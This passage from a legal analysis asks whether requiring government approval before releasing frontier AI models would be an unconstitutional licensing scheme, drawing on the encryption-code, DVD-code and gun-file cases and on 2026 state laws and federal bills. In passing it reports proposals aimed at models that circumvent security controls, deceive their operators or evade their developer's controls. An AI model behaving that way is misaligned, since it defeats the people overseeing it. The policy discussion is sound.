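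The model's common uses are a better measure. Barthold cites a 2025 poll in which 60% of American adults, and 74% of those under 30, said they used AI to find information. The poll does not measure how much of a frontier model's total use is of this kind, and automated work for businesses may account for much of the total. But *Lakewood* requires only a common association with expression, not an exclusive one. A general model that millions of people consult about politics, history and their own writing seems to meet that requirement.

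The mix of uses may make censorship easier. Suppose an office dislikes the way a company's chatbot talks about the president, and the company's next model will run both the chatbot and its customers' warehouses. The office can threaten both businesses by delaying approval of the model. The company then has a stronger reason to make the chatbot agreeable to the office than it would if it sold only a chatbot.

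The government could also rely on *Moody*. The Supreme Court sent those cases back because a court hearing a facial challenge must consider the full range of situations a law covers, not just the most expressive one. A law that defines frontier models by computing power might also cover a model built only to design proteins. The government would argue that a chatbot developer cannot have the whole law struck down by discussing only chatbots.

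The developer would answer that the defect in a *Lakewood* case is the official's unlimited power, which is the same for every application. It is unclear how a court would reconcile the two cases. A cautious developer would also challenge the law as it applies to its own model, which is the kind of challenge xAI brought against AB 2013.

The answer also depends on the kind of model. Paradis limits the argument for strict scrutiny to language models, and assumes that a protein-folding model has only whatever protection scientific data has. A pre-release approval requirement for specialized biology models would therefore be much harder to challenge under the nexus test, but it would not cover general chatbots that could give a novice the same help.

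## How have courts treated government licensing of software?

In the 1990s, the federal government treated encryption software as a weapon and required a license to post it on the internet. The lawsuits challenging that requirement are the closest precedents for judging a rule that AI developers must get approval before releasing a model. One appeals court struck down the license requirement under *Lakewood* and *Freedman*, then withdrew its opinion. Judges in later software cases have mostly focused on what the code does and have not reached *Freedman*.

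### A license to post four pages of code

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption method he called Snuffle. He described it in a paper and two programs, and later wrote out the steps in English. Judge Betty Fletcher noted in the appeals court's opinion, *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), that the code would have filled fewer than four printed pages. Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish any of this. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a license to "export" the paper, the code or the instructions. In June 1995, after he sued, the department said the paper was not restricted after all.

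Snuffle was partly a political argument. The government controlled encryption programs but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short output that is very hard to reverse. Bernstein thought this distinction was absurd because anyone could build an encryption system around a hash function, and he wrote Snuffle to prove it. His code left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until someone added one.

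Trial judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled for Bernstein in 1996. President Clinton then moved the licensing of nonmilitary encryption to the Commerce Department, and Bernstein challenged the new rules too. In August 1997, Patel barred the government from enforcing them against him or anyone else who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. She put that order on hold while the government appealed.

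Under the Commerce Department's rules, posting encryption code online counted as exporting it unless the person posting it took precautions to keep it from going abroad. The same code in a printed book was exempt, although the government reserved the right to restrict print that was easy to scan. Officials considered license applications case by case and asked whether the export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". They had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the President, who had no deadline. A rejected applicant could appeal within the department, which had to answer "within a reasonable time", but no court could review the final decision.

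The Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein 2-1 on May 6, 1999. Judge Fletcher first considered whether Bernstein could challenge the export rules on their face under *Lakewood*. She readily found that the rules gave officials unbridled discretion, since they could justify almost any refusal on grounds as broad as national security and foreign policy. The harder issue was whether exporting code was closely enough tied to expression.

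She concluded that it was, because programmers write source code for people to read. A computer cannot run source code until another program translates it into object code, the ones and zeros the machine uses. Cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations, to state an idea precisely so that colleagues can test it. Bernstein had submitted extensive expert evidence of this, and the government offered nothing to rebut it.

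The government argued that it was regulating only the code's ability to control a computer. Fletcher answered that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this should not give officials the power to license speech. People now direct AI agents in ordinary English, so her example is no longer hypothetical.

She also rejected the comparison with a building code, because the export rules applied directly to scientific writing and regularly brought cryptographers' work before the same officials. Some cryptographers had already begun to censor themselves. Software vendors had told the National Research Council that they had good reason to keep quiet about their complaints, because they were at the mercy of the regulators.

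After allowing the facial challenge, Fletcher held that the rules lacked the first two *Freedman* safeguards, a short fixed period for a decision and prompt judicial review. The 90-day limit did little to prevent delay because officials could refer an application to the President, and a rejected applicant could not go to court at all. She therefore did not need to decide whether the government also had to go to court itself.

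### What the Ninth Circuit left open

In *Bernstein*, Judge Fletcher held that source code, as cryptographers use it, is expressive enough for the doctrine of prior restraint to apply. She also wrote that much other software surely is not expressive, so her holding is narrower than the idea that code is speech, for which lawyers often cite the case.

She expressed no opinion on object code, because Snuffle did not involve any and the record contained nothing about cryptographers using it to communicate. Patel's ruling had covered object code, and the appeals court left that part in place only because the judges could not separate object code from the rest of the regulations without rewriting them line by line. A developer who wants to publish model weights cannot cite the appeals court's decision as a holding that machine-readable files are speech.

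Fletcher also left open whether the export rules were content-based or content-neutral. All three judges agreed that the government's purpose did not matter to the prior restraint analysis. That view is harder to defend since *Thomas*, although the encryption rules would probably fail even the milder requirements of that decision. But an AI office with definite standards, whose refusals an ordinary court could review, would be more likely to survive a challenge than *Bernstein* alone suggests.

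Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, saw source code as a tool for building an encryption machine. He accepted that academics sometimes used it to discuss ideas, but thought that most people who obtained it wanted to keep their messages secret and that few could read it. He therefore did not consider exporting it "conduct commonly associated with expression", and would have let Bernstein challenge the rules only as they applied to him. Judge Myron Bright, whose vote gave Fletcher her majority, wrote separately that Nelson had a valid point about the code's function.

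The victory lasted less than five months. On September 30, 1999, a majority of the Ninth Circuit's eligible active judges voted to have a larger panel rehear the case, and Chief Judge Procter Hug's order in *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice* (1999) withdrew the opinion. The larger panel never decided the case because, as Judge Cheryl Krause explains in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the court dropped the rehearing as moot. Krause still finds the withdrawn opinion "illuminating", and other judges may find Fletcher's reasoning persuasive, but none has to follow it.

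### The same controls in other courts

Philip Karn, an engineer, wanted to export the book *Applied Cryptography* and a diskette containing source code for several of its algorithms. The State Department allowed the book but refused the diskette, according to Venable (1996), the law firm that represented him. The government could allow the book because a reader would have to type in or scan the code before using it. It could not offer the same compromise for a frontier model, because the model's billions of weights would be useless on paper.

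In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey ruled for the government. He assumed that the First Amendment protected the contents of Karn's diskette, but he found the export control content-neutral and upheld it under *O'Brien*. He declined to rule on Karn's facial challenge, so *Karn* does not show that the licensing procedure would satisfy *Freedman*. In 1997, an appeals court sent the case back after the government changed its licensing rules.

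Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. In 1997, the Commerce Department told him that four of the five programs he had submitted were subject to encryption export controls. The department said he could export the printed first chapter of his textbook, which contained encryption code, but might need a license for the electronic version.

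Judge James Gwin ruled against Junger in *Junger v. Daley* (1998). He reasoned that people export encryption source code mostly to transfer its functions, and that the code is not expressive enough for First Amendment protection. He also found the export rules content-neutral and refused to allow a facial challenge.

In April 2000, the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley*. Chief Judge Boyce Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. He held that the First Amendment protects source code, and that a judge should consider its function later, when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it.

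In *Junger*, the Sixth Circuit neither upheld nor struck down the export rules' license requirement. The court described intermediate scrutiny, saying the government must show that the harms are real and that the rule would relieve them, but it did not apply that test. The Commerce Department had just amended its rules, so the court sent the case back for the trial judge to consider whether Junger could bring a facial challenge to the new version.

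### Code that unlocks a DVD

In 1998, Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which prohibits breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works and distributing tools for doing so. Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, posted a program that decrypted DVDs. Film studios obtained an injunction, and the Second Circuit upheld it in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001).

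*Corley* is broader than *Bernstein* on what counts as speech. As Krause explains, the court presumed that the First Amendment protects both source code and object code when one programmer uses them to communicate with another. But it applied intermediate scrutiny and ruled for the studios, because the law restricted the program for its ability to make a computer decrypt a DVD. Nobody had to apply for a license, so the court did not address how an official may decide whether to grant one.

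A year before *Corley*, the Second Circuit decided a case closer to licensing, *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000). A company sold software that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures, and advised them to follow its signals without second-guessing. The court held that the government could require the company to register as a trading adviser because customers were supposed to follow the signals mechanically. In *Corley*, the court drew on this decision when it reasoned that a moment of human involvement does not turn a program's function into speech.

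A court could reasonably apply *Vartuli* to some uses of a frontier model and not to others. When the model acts as an agent and asks its user to click "approve" before each step of a network repair, it resembles the trading software in that case. A student who asks the same model why the Roman Republic fell, and then argues with the answer, is using it quite differently.

The D.C. Circuit followed *Corley* when two people challenged the DMCA. Matthew Green, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, wanted to publish a book on security research that included code for bypassing digital locks. Andrew Huang, an inventor, wanted to sell NeTVCR, a device for saving and editing protected video streams, and to publish its code. At oral argument, the government conceded that code written for people to read is expressive and that Green's book would be legal. Green therefore lacked standing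 to seek a preliminary injunction.

Huang lost in *Green v. United States Department of Justice* (2022). Judge David Tatel held that the law was content-neutral because it applies regardless of any message in the code. A judge has to read the code to learn what it does, but under the Supreme Court's billboard decision in *City of Austin*, that does not make the law content-based. Tatel concluded that the law "easily survives" intermediate scrutiny because Huang's device would have exposed almost any video on a modern television to piracy.

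This reasoning applies better to a hacking test than to a biology test, where the danger depends on a person understanding the model's answer and acting on it.

### When permission is not a speech license

Green and Huang also argued that the DMCA created a licensing scheme. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress decides which kinds of users may break digital locks for lawful purposes. The exemptions have covered university researchers who analyze large collections of books, and documentary filmmakers who use short clips. Green had asked for an exemption in 2015 and considered the one he got too narrow, while Huang's request had been refused.

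They argued that people had to persuade an official before they could speak, under standards that included any "other factors as the Librarian considers appropriate". They also objected that the law did not provide prompt judicial review. These are standard *Lakewood* and *Freedman* arguments.

Judge Cornelia Pillard rejected them in *Green v. United States Department of Justice* (2024), holding that the exemption process "is not a speech-licensing scheme". Breaking a digital lock is not closely enough tied to expression, she reasoned, because people do it to repair cars and MRI machines or to steal movies, whereas every newspaper rack distributes speech. She compared the DMCA to a trespass law, which can stop a protest but also applies to people who are not expressing anything. *Freedman* therefore did not apply, and Pillard did not need to find that the Librarian's standards were definite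 or court review quick enough. Someone could still sue if the Librarian refused an exemption because of a user's viewpoint.

The government would rely on *Green* to defend an approval requirement, since a frontier model also has many uses that express nothing. A developer would answer that breaking a digital lock ordinarily gives someone access to a device or a file, while using a chatbot ordinarily produces text for someone to read. That answer would probably persuade many judges if the model were a chatbot.

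Pillard also noted that filmmakers could get a clip in other ways, by paying for a license, recording the screen or reenacting the scene. Fletcher had given such alternatives no weight. She pointed out that Adam Smith wrote *The Wealth of Nations* without equations or graphs, and that this would not justify making economists get a license to publish equations or graphs. The two approaches are hard to reconcile, and only Pillard's is binding anywhere.

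Unlike an office that approves models one by one, the Librarian also makes rules for whole classes of users. An exemption for documentary filmmakers covers all of them, including those who never asked. Approving models individually gives an office far more opportunity to punish a particular company. Congress could reduce that danger by having the office exempt, as a class, every model that scores below a published threshold on a published test.

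The choice of court could matter too. Trial judges in Washington, D.C., must follow *Green*, but a California developer could usually sue a federal agency in California, where the Ninth Circuit's broader reading of the nexus test in *Epona* and *Spirit of Aloha* would apply. Congress could prevent this by requiring developers to sue in Washington.

### Files for printing a gun

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns on a 3D printer. In 2013, the State Department told the company to take its files down while officials determined whether they needed export approval, under the same weapons rules that Bernstein had first faced. The company sued. In 2016, the Fifth Circuit refused, 2-1, to stop the government from enforcing the rules while the case proceeded, because the majority thought the risk to national security outweighed the harm to the company. The majority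 did not decide whether the rules violated the First Amendment, and the government settled in 2018.

New Jersey's attorney general sent the company a cease-and-desist letter in July 2018, according to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026). That November, the legislature made it a crime to give anyone in the state except registered or licensed gun manufacturers digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun. The law bans giving files to certain people but does not require distributors to get an official's permission, so it is not a licensing scheme for publishers.

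On February 12, 2026, the Third Circuit unanimously ruled for New Jersey. Krause rejected the idea that all code is speech. A developer has to show that the law burdens a particular use of the code that expresses or communicates ideas. A court should consider the code's technical nature, its purpose, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and what, if anything, it communicates. She thought *Junger*'s comparison of code to a musical score failed because a score has no purely functional use, whereas code can make a machine do something that expresses nothing.

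Krause found a better comparison in older cases about aeronautical charts, which courts have treated more like a compass than a book even though they convey information. A model's answers are hard to classify this way because some people rely on them without question, as a pilot relies on a chart, while others treat them as a draft or an opinion.

Defense Distributed lost because it did not explain in its complaint what its files did or communicated. It listed file formats and asserted that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value "in the abstract". The company had declined the trial judge's offer to let it add details.

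The Third Circuit therefore did not decide whether files for printing guns are speech, or whether New Jersey had imposed a prior restraint. Everytown Law, which had filed a brief supporting New Jersey, overstates the ruling in the title of its article *In groundbreaking decision Third Circuit finds no constitutional barrier to regulating distribution* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) describes the opinion more accurately, reporting that technology companies now have a better chance of protecting their code, depending on how expressive judges find it.

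Krause decided that the phrase "may be used to program" is clear enough for a criminal law. This could help a legislature that wants to define forbidden models by what they can do. But New Jersey's law requires the state to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a file can do what the law describes. If models needed approval before release, an official would make that judgment instead, and *Lakewood* might require a more definite standard.

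The company has petitioned the Supreme Court to review the ruling. Defense Distributed (2026) argues that the appeals courts now disagree about when the First Amendment covers code, and asks whether communicative code is covered "without more". New Jersey waived its right to respond, but the Court requested a response in September. The state filed its opposition on November 25, according to the Supreme Court docket in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), and the justices had not acted on the petition by December 2.

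The table includes some laws that did not require a license, because governments would still cite those cases to defend an AI rule.

| Case | What the government licensed or restricted | Test | *Freedman* reached? | Who won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Karn* (D.D.C. 1996) | License to export a diskette of encryption code | *O'Brien* | No | Government; appeals court later sent the case back |
| *Bernstein* (9th Cir. 1999) | License to export encryption code or post it online | *Lakewood*, then *Freedman* | Yes; the rules lacked the first two safeguards | Bernstein; court later withdrew the opinion |
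| *Junger* (6th Cir. 2000) | License to export encryption code or post it online | Described intermediate scrutiny without applying it | No | Junger, on whether source code is protected; the rest went back to the trial court |
| *Corley* (2d Cir. 2001) | Ban on distributing DVD-unlocking tools | Intermediate scrutiny | No | Film studios |
| *Defense Distributed* (5th Cir. 2016) | Export approval for gun files | Balance of harms | No | Government, on temporary relief only |
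| *Green* (D.C. Cir. 2022) | Ban on breaking digital locks and distributing tools to do so | Intermediate scrutiny | No | Government, on temporary relief only |
| *Green* (D.C. Cir. 2024) | Exemptions from the ban on breaking digital locks | *Lakewood*'s nexus test | No; the challenge failed the nexus test | Government |
| *Defense Distributed* (3d Cir. 2026) | Ban on giving gun files to people who are not registered or licensed manufacturers | Whether the use of the code is expressive | No | New Jersey; petition pending |

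### From source code to model weights

The export office in *Bernstein* is much like the hypothetical office that could refuse any AI model it found "unsafe". Both apply a standard that could justify almost any refusal, and both have a deadline that officials can avoid. The comparison is closest when a developer wants to publish weights online, since anyone abroad can download them. The government has already applied export law to AI models, in a 2026 order on Anthropic's Claude.

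But a developer would first have to show that the release is closely enough tied to expression, which is harder for weights than for Snuffle. Bernstein wrote Snuffle for other cryptographers to read, whereas training produces weights automatically and most people who download them want to run the model. Nelson's description of encryption code as a tool fits weights better than it fit Snuffle. *Corley*'s presumption in favor of object code might help a laboratory that shares weights with other researchers, but it would be less help for a release to ordinary customers.

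Evidence could make a large difference. Bernstein won with detailed statements from people in his field, while Defense Distributed lost with general claims about the value of its files. A university laboratory could show that it publishes weights so others can check its results, and that researchers study them to learn how the model represents ideas. A company could show how many of its users write essays or ask about politics. Neither would be certain to win, but a court following Krause could at least consider who is communicating with whom.

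The software cases are less useful for a hosted model because Bernstein, Junger and Corley all wanted to give people copies of code, and a company that hosts its model does not give out copies of it.

Snuffle was meant to scramble messages, and Corley's program unlocked DVDs, so judges could separate what that code communicated to a reader from what it made a computer do. A language model's main function, however, is to produce text for people to read. This difference favors the developer, because a court cannot treat everything the model does as non-speech unless it first decides that the text is not speech.

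## Which AI testing laws and bills make release depend on permission?

None of the three state laws on frontier AI requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish and report, and Illinois also requires them to hire an auditor. The 2026 federal proposals range from imposing similar duties to requiring approval before release, and none had become law by early December.

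The verbs in each measure are a good guide to whether release depends on permission, because a developer can "publish" a report on its own but can "obtain" approval only from someone else. Duties are harder to classify when a developer seems to control them but cannot complete them until an official or an auditor acts.

### What the three states require

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The developer must also publish a report on each new model before or when it deploys the model, but no official has to read the report before the release.

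The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in 2025, prohibited deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments dropped the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. Even under the original version, developers would have judged the risk themselves without needing the state's approval, and the state could have sued later if it disagreed.

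Neither state has a clear way to verify that developers follow their own frameworks, according to Akerman, a law firm that analyzed Illinois's SB 315 just before the governor signed it. Illinois added annual audits. Its law covers companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, perhaps a dozen in all. The main duties begin on January 1, 2028.

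Under SB 315, a developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments before it deploys a new model. It must also hire an independent auditor with access to unredacted documents to report on whether it has substantially complied with the law. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit, and to send copies to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but no official can refuse to allow a release because of a bad audit.

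A framework can still restrict a release, because a developer has to follow what it published. If a company's framework promises not to release a model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and the company releases one anyway, Illinois could penalize it for breaking that promise. The law therefore does more than require disclosure, but it is not a license, because the company writes and applies the rule itself and can be penalized only after release. The company could also have promised less, which makes the law weaker as safety policy but easier to defend in court.

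The main First Amendment dispute over these laws therefore concerns compelled speech. Akerman thinks courts could apply the lenient test of *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) to SB 315. Under that test, the government may make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" if the disclosure is reasonably related to preventing deception. The firm contrasts SB 315 with a California law that made social media companies reveal their policies on hate speech and misinformation. The Ninth Circuit objected to that law because it forced companies to give opinions on contentious issues.

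A company's model-testing procedure is less contentious than its definition of hate speech, but some of what SB 315 requires is closer to a forecast than a fact. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, complained that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without established standards. As long as auditors only write reports, this matters less than it would if a release depended on their conclusions.

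### California's earlier attempt

SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers to assess their models and add reasonable safeguards before releasing them, and to submit to third-party audits. It would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and created a Board of Frontier Models.

One way to comply was to certify that a model lacked the dangerous capabilities, but "certify" is ambiguous. The certificate is only a condition if the developer may release the model as soon as it files, leaving officials who disagree to sue, but it is an application for a license if officials can block the release by rejecting it.

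Paradis's First Amendment objection to such bills goes beyond procedure, because the argument for strict scrutiny applies even if no official has to approve anything. Governor Gavin Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but he vetoed the bill, so no court had to choose between Paradis's argument and the Lawfare essay's defense of the bill.

The licensing objection to SB 1047 was weaker. A ban on unreasonably risky releases works more like defamation law than film censorship, because the developer may release a model on its own judgment and defend that decision later. The ban could still deter lawful releases, since a developer that cannot predict what a jury will find "unreasonable" may withhold a harmless model, much as the bookseller in *Smith v. California* might have stocked fewer books.

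### From auditors to approval in Congress

In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which borrowed heavily from the states. Under the draft, a frontier developer "shall publish" a report before or while deploying a model, and a large frontier developer "shall retain" an independent verification organization to audit it at least twice a year.

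The draft would require auditors, rather than developers, to get a license. They would apply to the director of CAISI, the federal testing office, which the draft would write into law. Licensed auditors would assess whether each developer's precautions are adequate. The draft defines adequate precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

These auditors only make recommendations, although that standard would be very loose if they could refuse a release. If an auditor finds a problem, the developer must describe the corrective actions it has taken, "if any", so it could disagree with the recommendations and release the model anyway. The penalty for violating the publication rules is up to $1 million a day, and the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction to enforce them. A court might conceivably order a developer to hold a model until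 it published an overdue report, but the developer could end the delay by publishing the report.

Regulators might have made the draft's requirements stricter. The draft would let the Commerce Department issue rules on the "thresholds, methodologies, and other considerations" that developers use to manage catastrophic risk, and would direct CAISI's director to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. If those rules made a developer fix each problem to the auditor's satisfaction before deploying a model, they would come close to an approval requirement that Congress had never explicitly voted for. A developer would argue that the statute did not authorize such rules, and would have a decent case because the audit provisions treat corrective action as a recommendation.

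Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would also have overridden some state laws for three years. Its sponsors turned the draft into the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan has since revised.

Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar wanted to go further in their negotiations. In September, Stan reported that their bill would make developers design products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government "block" certain unsafe models. A company could challenge a block in federal court. The negotiators also discussed letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

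"Block" could mean a power to issue stop orders, where a model can be released unless the government acts against it, or an approval gate, where every model has to wait for the government's decision. The secretary's request for proof is similarly unclear, because it is only a reporting duty unless the developer has to satisfy the secretary before release. Stan found no published text that would answer this. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill by September 29 and that Cruz said any committee vote would have to come after the election.

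Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of those talks and released her own six-point framework on October 7. Under that framework, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), NIST would set standards, government and third-party testers would examine models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance. A committee aide suggested that government experts might test for weapons capabilities, while outside groups might test whether AI agents deceive their operators.

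Cantwell's framework has no legislative text, and the aide said the enforcement mechanism was still to be decided, so it is not yet clear whether release would depend on permission. "Continuous" testing could begin after release and never delay a model, or developers might have to complete a round of tests first. The framework also calls for "heightened review" of models with dangerous capabilities, which could mean closer monitoring or a power to block release.

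In September, OpenAI asked Congress to require "alignment-evaluation gates" before deployment, which are checks on whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Its other requests included common testing protocols and prompt written notice when a model circumvents security controls (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). In 2023, the company had openly advocated licensing frontier models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

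Whether a gate amounts to a license depends on who decides if the test result is good enough. It is an approval gate if an official decides, but a duty to test if OpenAI runs the evaluation and makes that decision itself. OpenAI's other 2026 plan, under which an evaluator could not block deployment, suggests that the company may prefer the weaker requirement, a duty to test.

Two proposals from late in the year more clearly make release depend on permission. One is the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and calls it "a full-on licensing regime".

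Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment, including models meant only for internal use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Most of this would begin 18 months after enactment, but the secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. The earlier outline, in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), limited emergency orders to cases of "serious and immediate danger".

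The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to "maintain the technical capability to throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). That would be a stop order, and a company that hosts its own model could comply with the Act without asking permission before release. But a developer can't shut down copies of the weights on other people's computers. If the duty extends to those copies, it would amount to a ban on publishing the weights of covered models. Such a ban would restrict publication more than many licenses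 would, though it isn't a license, because developers would have no permission to seek.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What the developer must do | Can someone refuse a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Enacted | Publish a framework and reports; comply with the framework | No |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Enacted, then amended | Similar to SB 53 | No |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Enacted; main duties start in 2028 | Publish, comply and retain an auditor | No |
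| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in 2024 | Certify safety or add safeguards | No, but the bill banned unreasonably risky releases |
| Great American AI Act | Draft; replaced by the FRONTIER Act | Publish and retain a licensed auditor | Not under its publication and audit duties |
| Senate negotiators' bill | Talks stalled in September; text unpublished | Design models to prevent catastrophic risks | Yes, the government |
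| Cantwell's framework | Principles only | Undergo testing and audits | Undecided |
| OpenAI's proposal | Company request to Congress | Go through an evaluation gate | Depends on who controls the gate |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced | Maintain the ability to shut a model down | No; officials could order a shutdown later |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Submit to government testing and meet federal standards | Yes, the commerce secretary |
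| MONITOR Act | Announced December 3 | Obtain approval | Yes |

### When does a duty to test become a license?

A developer that only has to run a test and record the result can release the model whatever the result is. If the First Amendment protects release, the testing duty may still need to be justified, since a university laboratory might be unable to afford the test. But a court would weigh that burden under *O'Brien* or a similar standard, and there would be no refusal to review under *Freedman*.

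Tests run by the government are different because the government can delay them. Suppose Congress gave CAISI no veto but prohibited release until CAISI had finished its evaluation. A staff shortage could then hold up a model for as long as a refusal would. The Dallas inspections in *FW/PBS* had the same defect. Congress could avoid it by requiring developers to give CAISI access for a fixed number of days, then letting them release the model whether or not CAISI had finished its evaluation.

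Congress could also require a passing score by publishing a test and making it illegal to release a model that fails. If developers grade their own models and courts hear any disputes later, the rule is a ban that developers apply themselves. But if a developer needs an official's grade before release, the official is issuing a license, even if the test is identical and the statute calls the result an "evaluation".

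### A waiting period

None of the three state laws makes a developer file a notice and wait. Federal merger law shows how such a rule could work. Companies planning a large merger usually have to notify antitrust officials and wait 30 days. They may then complete the deal unless a court has stopped it. The officials can't block the merger themselves, but they can extend the wait by demanding more information.

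An AI law with only the 30-day wait would set a condition on release. The developer would know on the day it filed when it could publish, and officials who wanted to stop it would have to persuade a judge. The power to demand more information makes the system more like a license, because officials can decide which companies wait longer. A power to reject filings as incomplete has the same effect, unless the statute lists exactly what a complete filing contains. If the statute only required "adequate" safety information, officials could restart the wait for a developer they disliked.

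Even a wait that officials cannot extend might be unconstitutional if release is speech. In *Thomas v. Collins*, Texas officials had to issue an organizer's card to anyone who supplied the required information, but the Supreme Court still would not let the state require one before a speech to workers. A developer could cite the case against a filing requirement that leaves officials no discretion. The analogy is not very close, though, because the union leader was addressing a crowd, while a company that has trained a model for months can usually plan for another 30 days. The government also has a reason for the delay that Texas lacked, since its testers can use the time to look for dangers.

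### A private auditor who can say no

The First Amendment restricts the government, so a private auditor who refuses to endorse a model does not ordinarily violate it. But if the law forbids a developer to release a model without the auditor's signature, the state enforces the refusal, and it should not escape *Freedman* by delegating the decision. In a similar case about films, *Engdahl v. Kenosha* (1970), a federal court in Wisconsin blocked a city ordinance that used the movie industry's own ratings to keep minors out of certain films.

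Under a draft bill that Anthropic gave to lawmakers, an evaluator's finding could have legal consequences without being a veto. Politico obtained the draft, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes it. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. If they found an "imminent enumerated risk", they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment.

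The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. A developer whose model posed no such risk would not need anyone's approval to release it. An evaluator's report could lead the government to act, but the evaluator could not block the release.

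Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the draft arguably makes it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is now. That may be a good reason to oppose the draft, but its narrow grounds for refusing a release also distinguish it from a general licensing scheme. A court could check a refusal against a short list of harms, although officials would still have to estimate whether a model was likely to cause one.

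Congress could make the evaluator a licensor by adding one sentence that bars developers from deploying a model without a certificate from a registered evaluator. If one evaluator refused, the developer might be able to hire another, which it could not do with a single government office. That would weaken the argument that one person controls its speech, but the choice would help little if only two or three firms can do the work. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, warned that Illinois had no infrastructure, standards or qualified evaluators in place for its audits. A developer that cannot find an auditor risks a penalty under SB 315, whereas a certificate rule would prevent it from releasing its model.

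The government could also influence an auditor's decision without making it. Under the Great American AI Act draft, CAISI would have to revoke an auditor's license if models the auditor had verified failed to meet the acceptable level of risk. An auditor might therefore refuse a doubtful model to protect its license. But developers pay the auditor, so it may lose clients if it refuses too often. If the certificate were mandatory, a court would need to consider both pressures to determine how independent the auditor was.

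It would also matter whether developers could appeal an auditor's refusal under the statute or try another auditor. If they could do neither, a private company's refusal would be final, whereas Ronald Freedman could have asked a Baltimore court to overrule Maryland's censors.

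## Can a voluntary government review work as a license?

A voluntary review works as a license if a developer has good reason to think that officials will punish it for releasing a model without their agreement. No federal statute required developers to get approval before releasing frontier models in 2026, but a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models for 18 days that June, and OpenAI limited a launch because the government asked it to. The order was mandatory, but the request is harder to classify. The best guide to it is the Supreme Court's case law on informal censorship.

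### An order that ruled out licensing

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities and withheld it from wide release. Some Trump administration officials publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, took a different approach.

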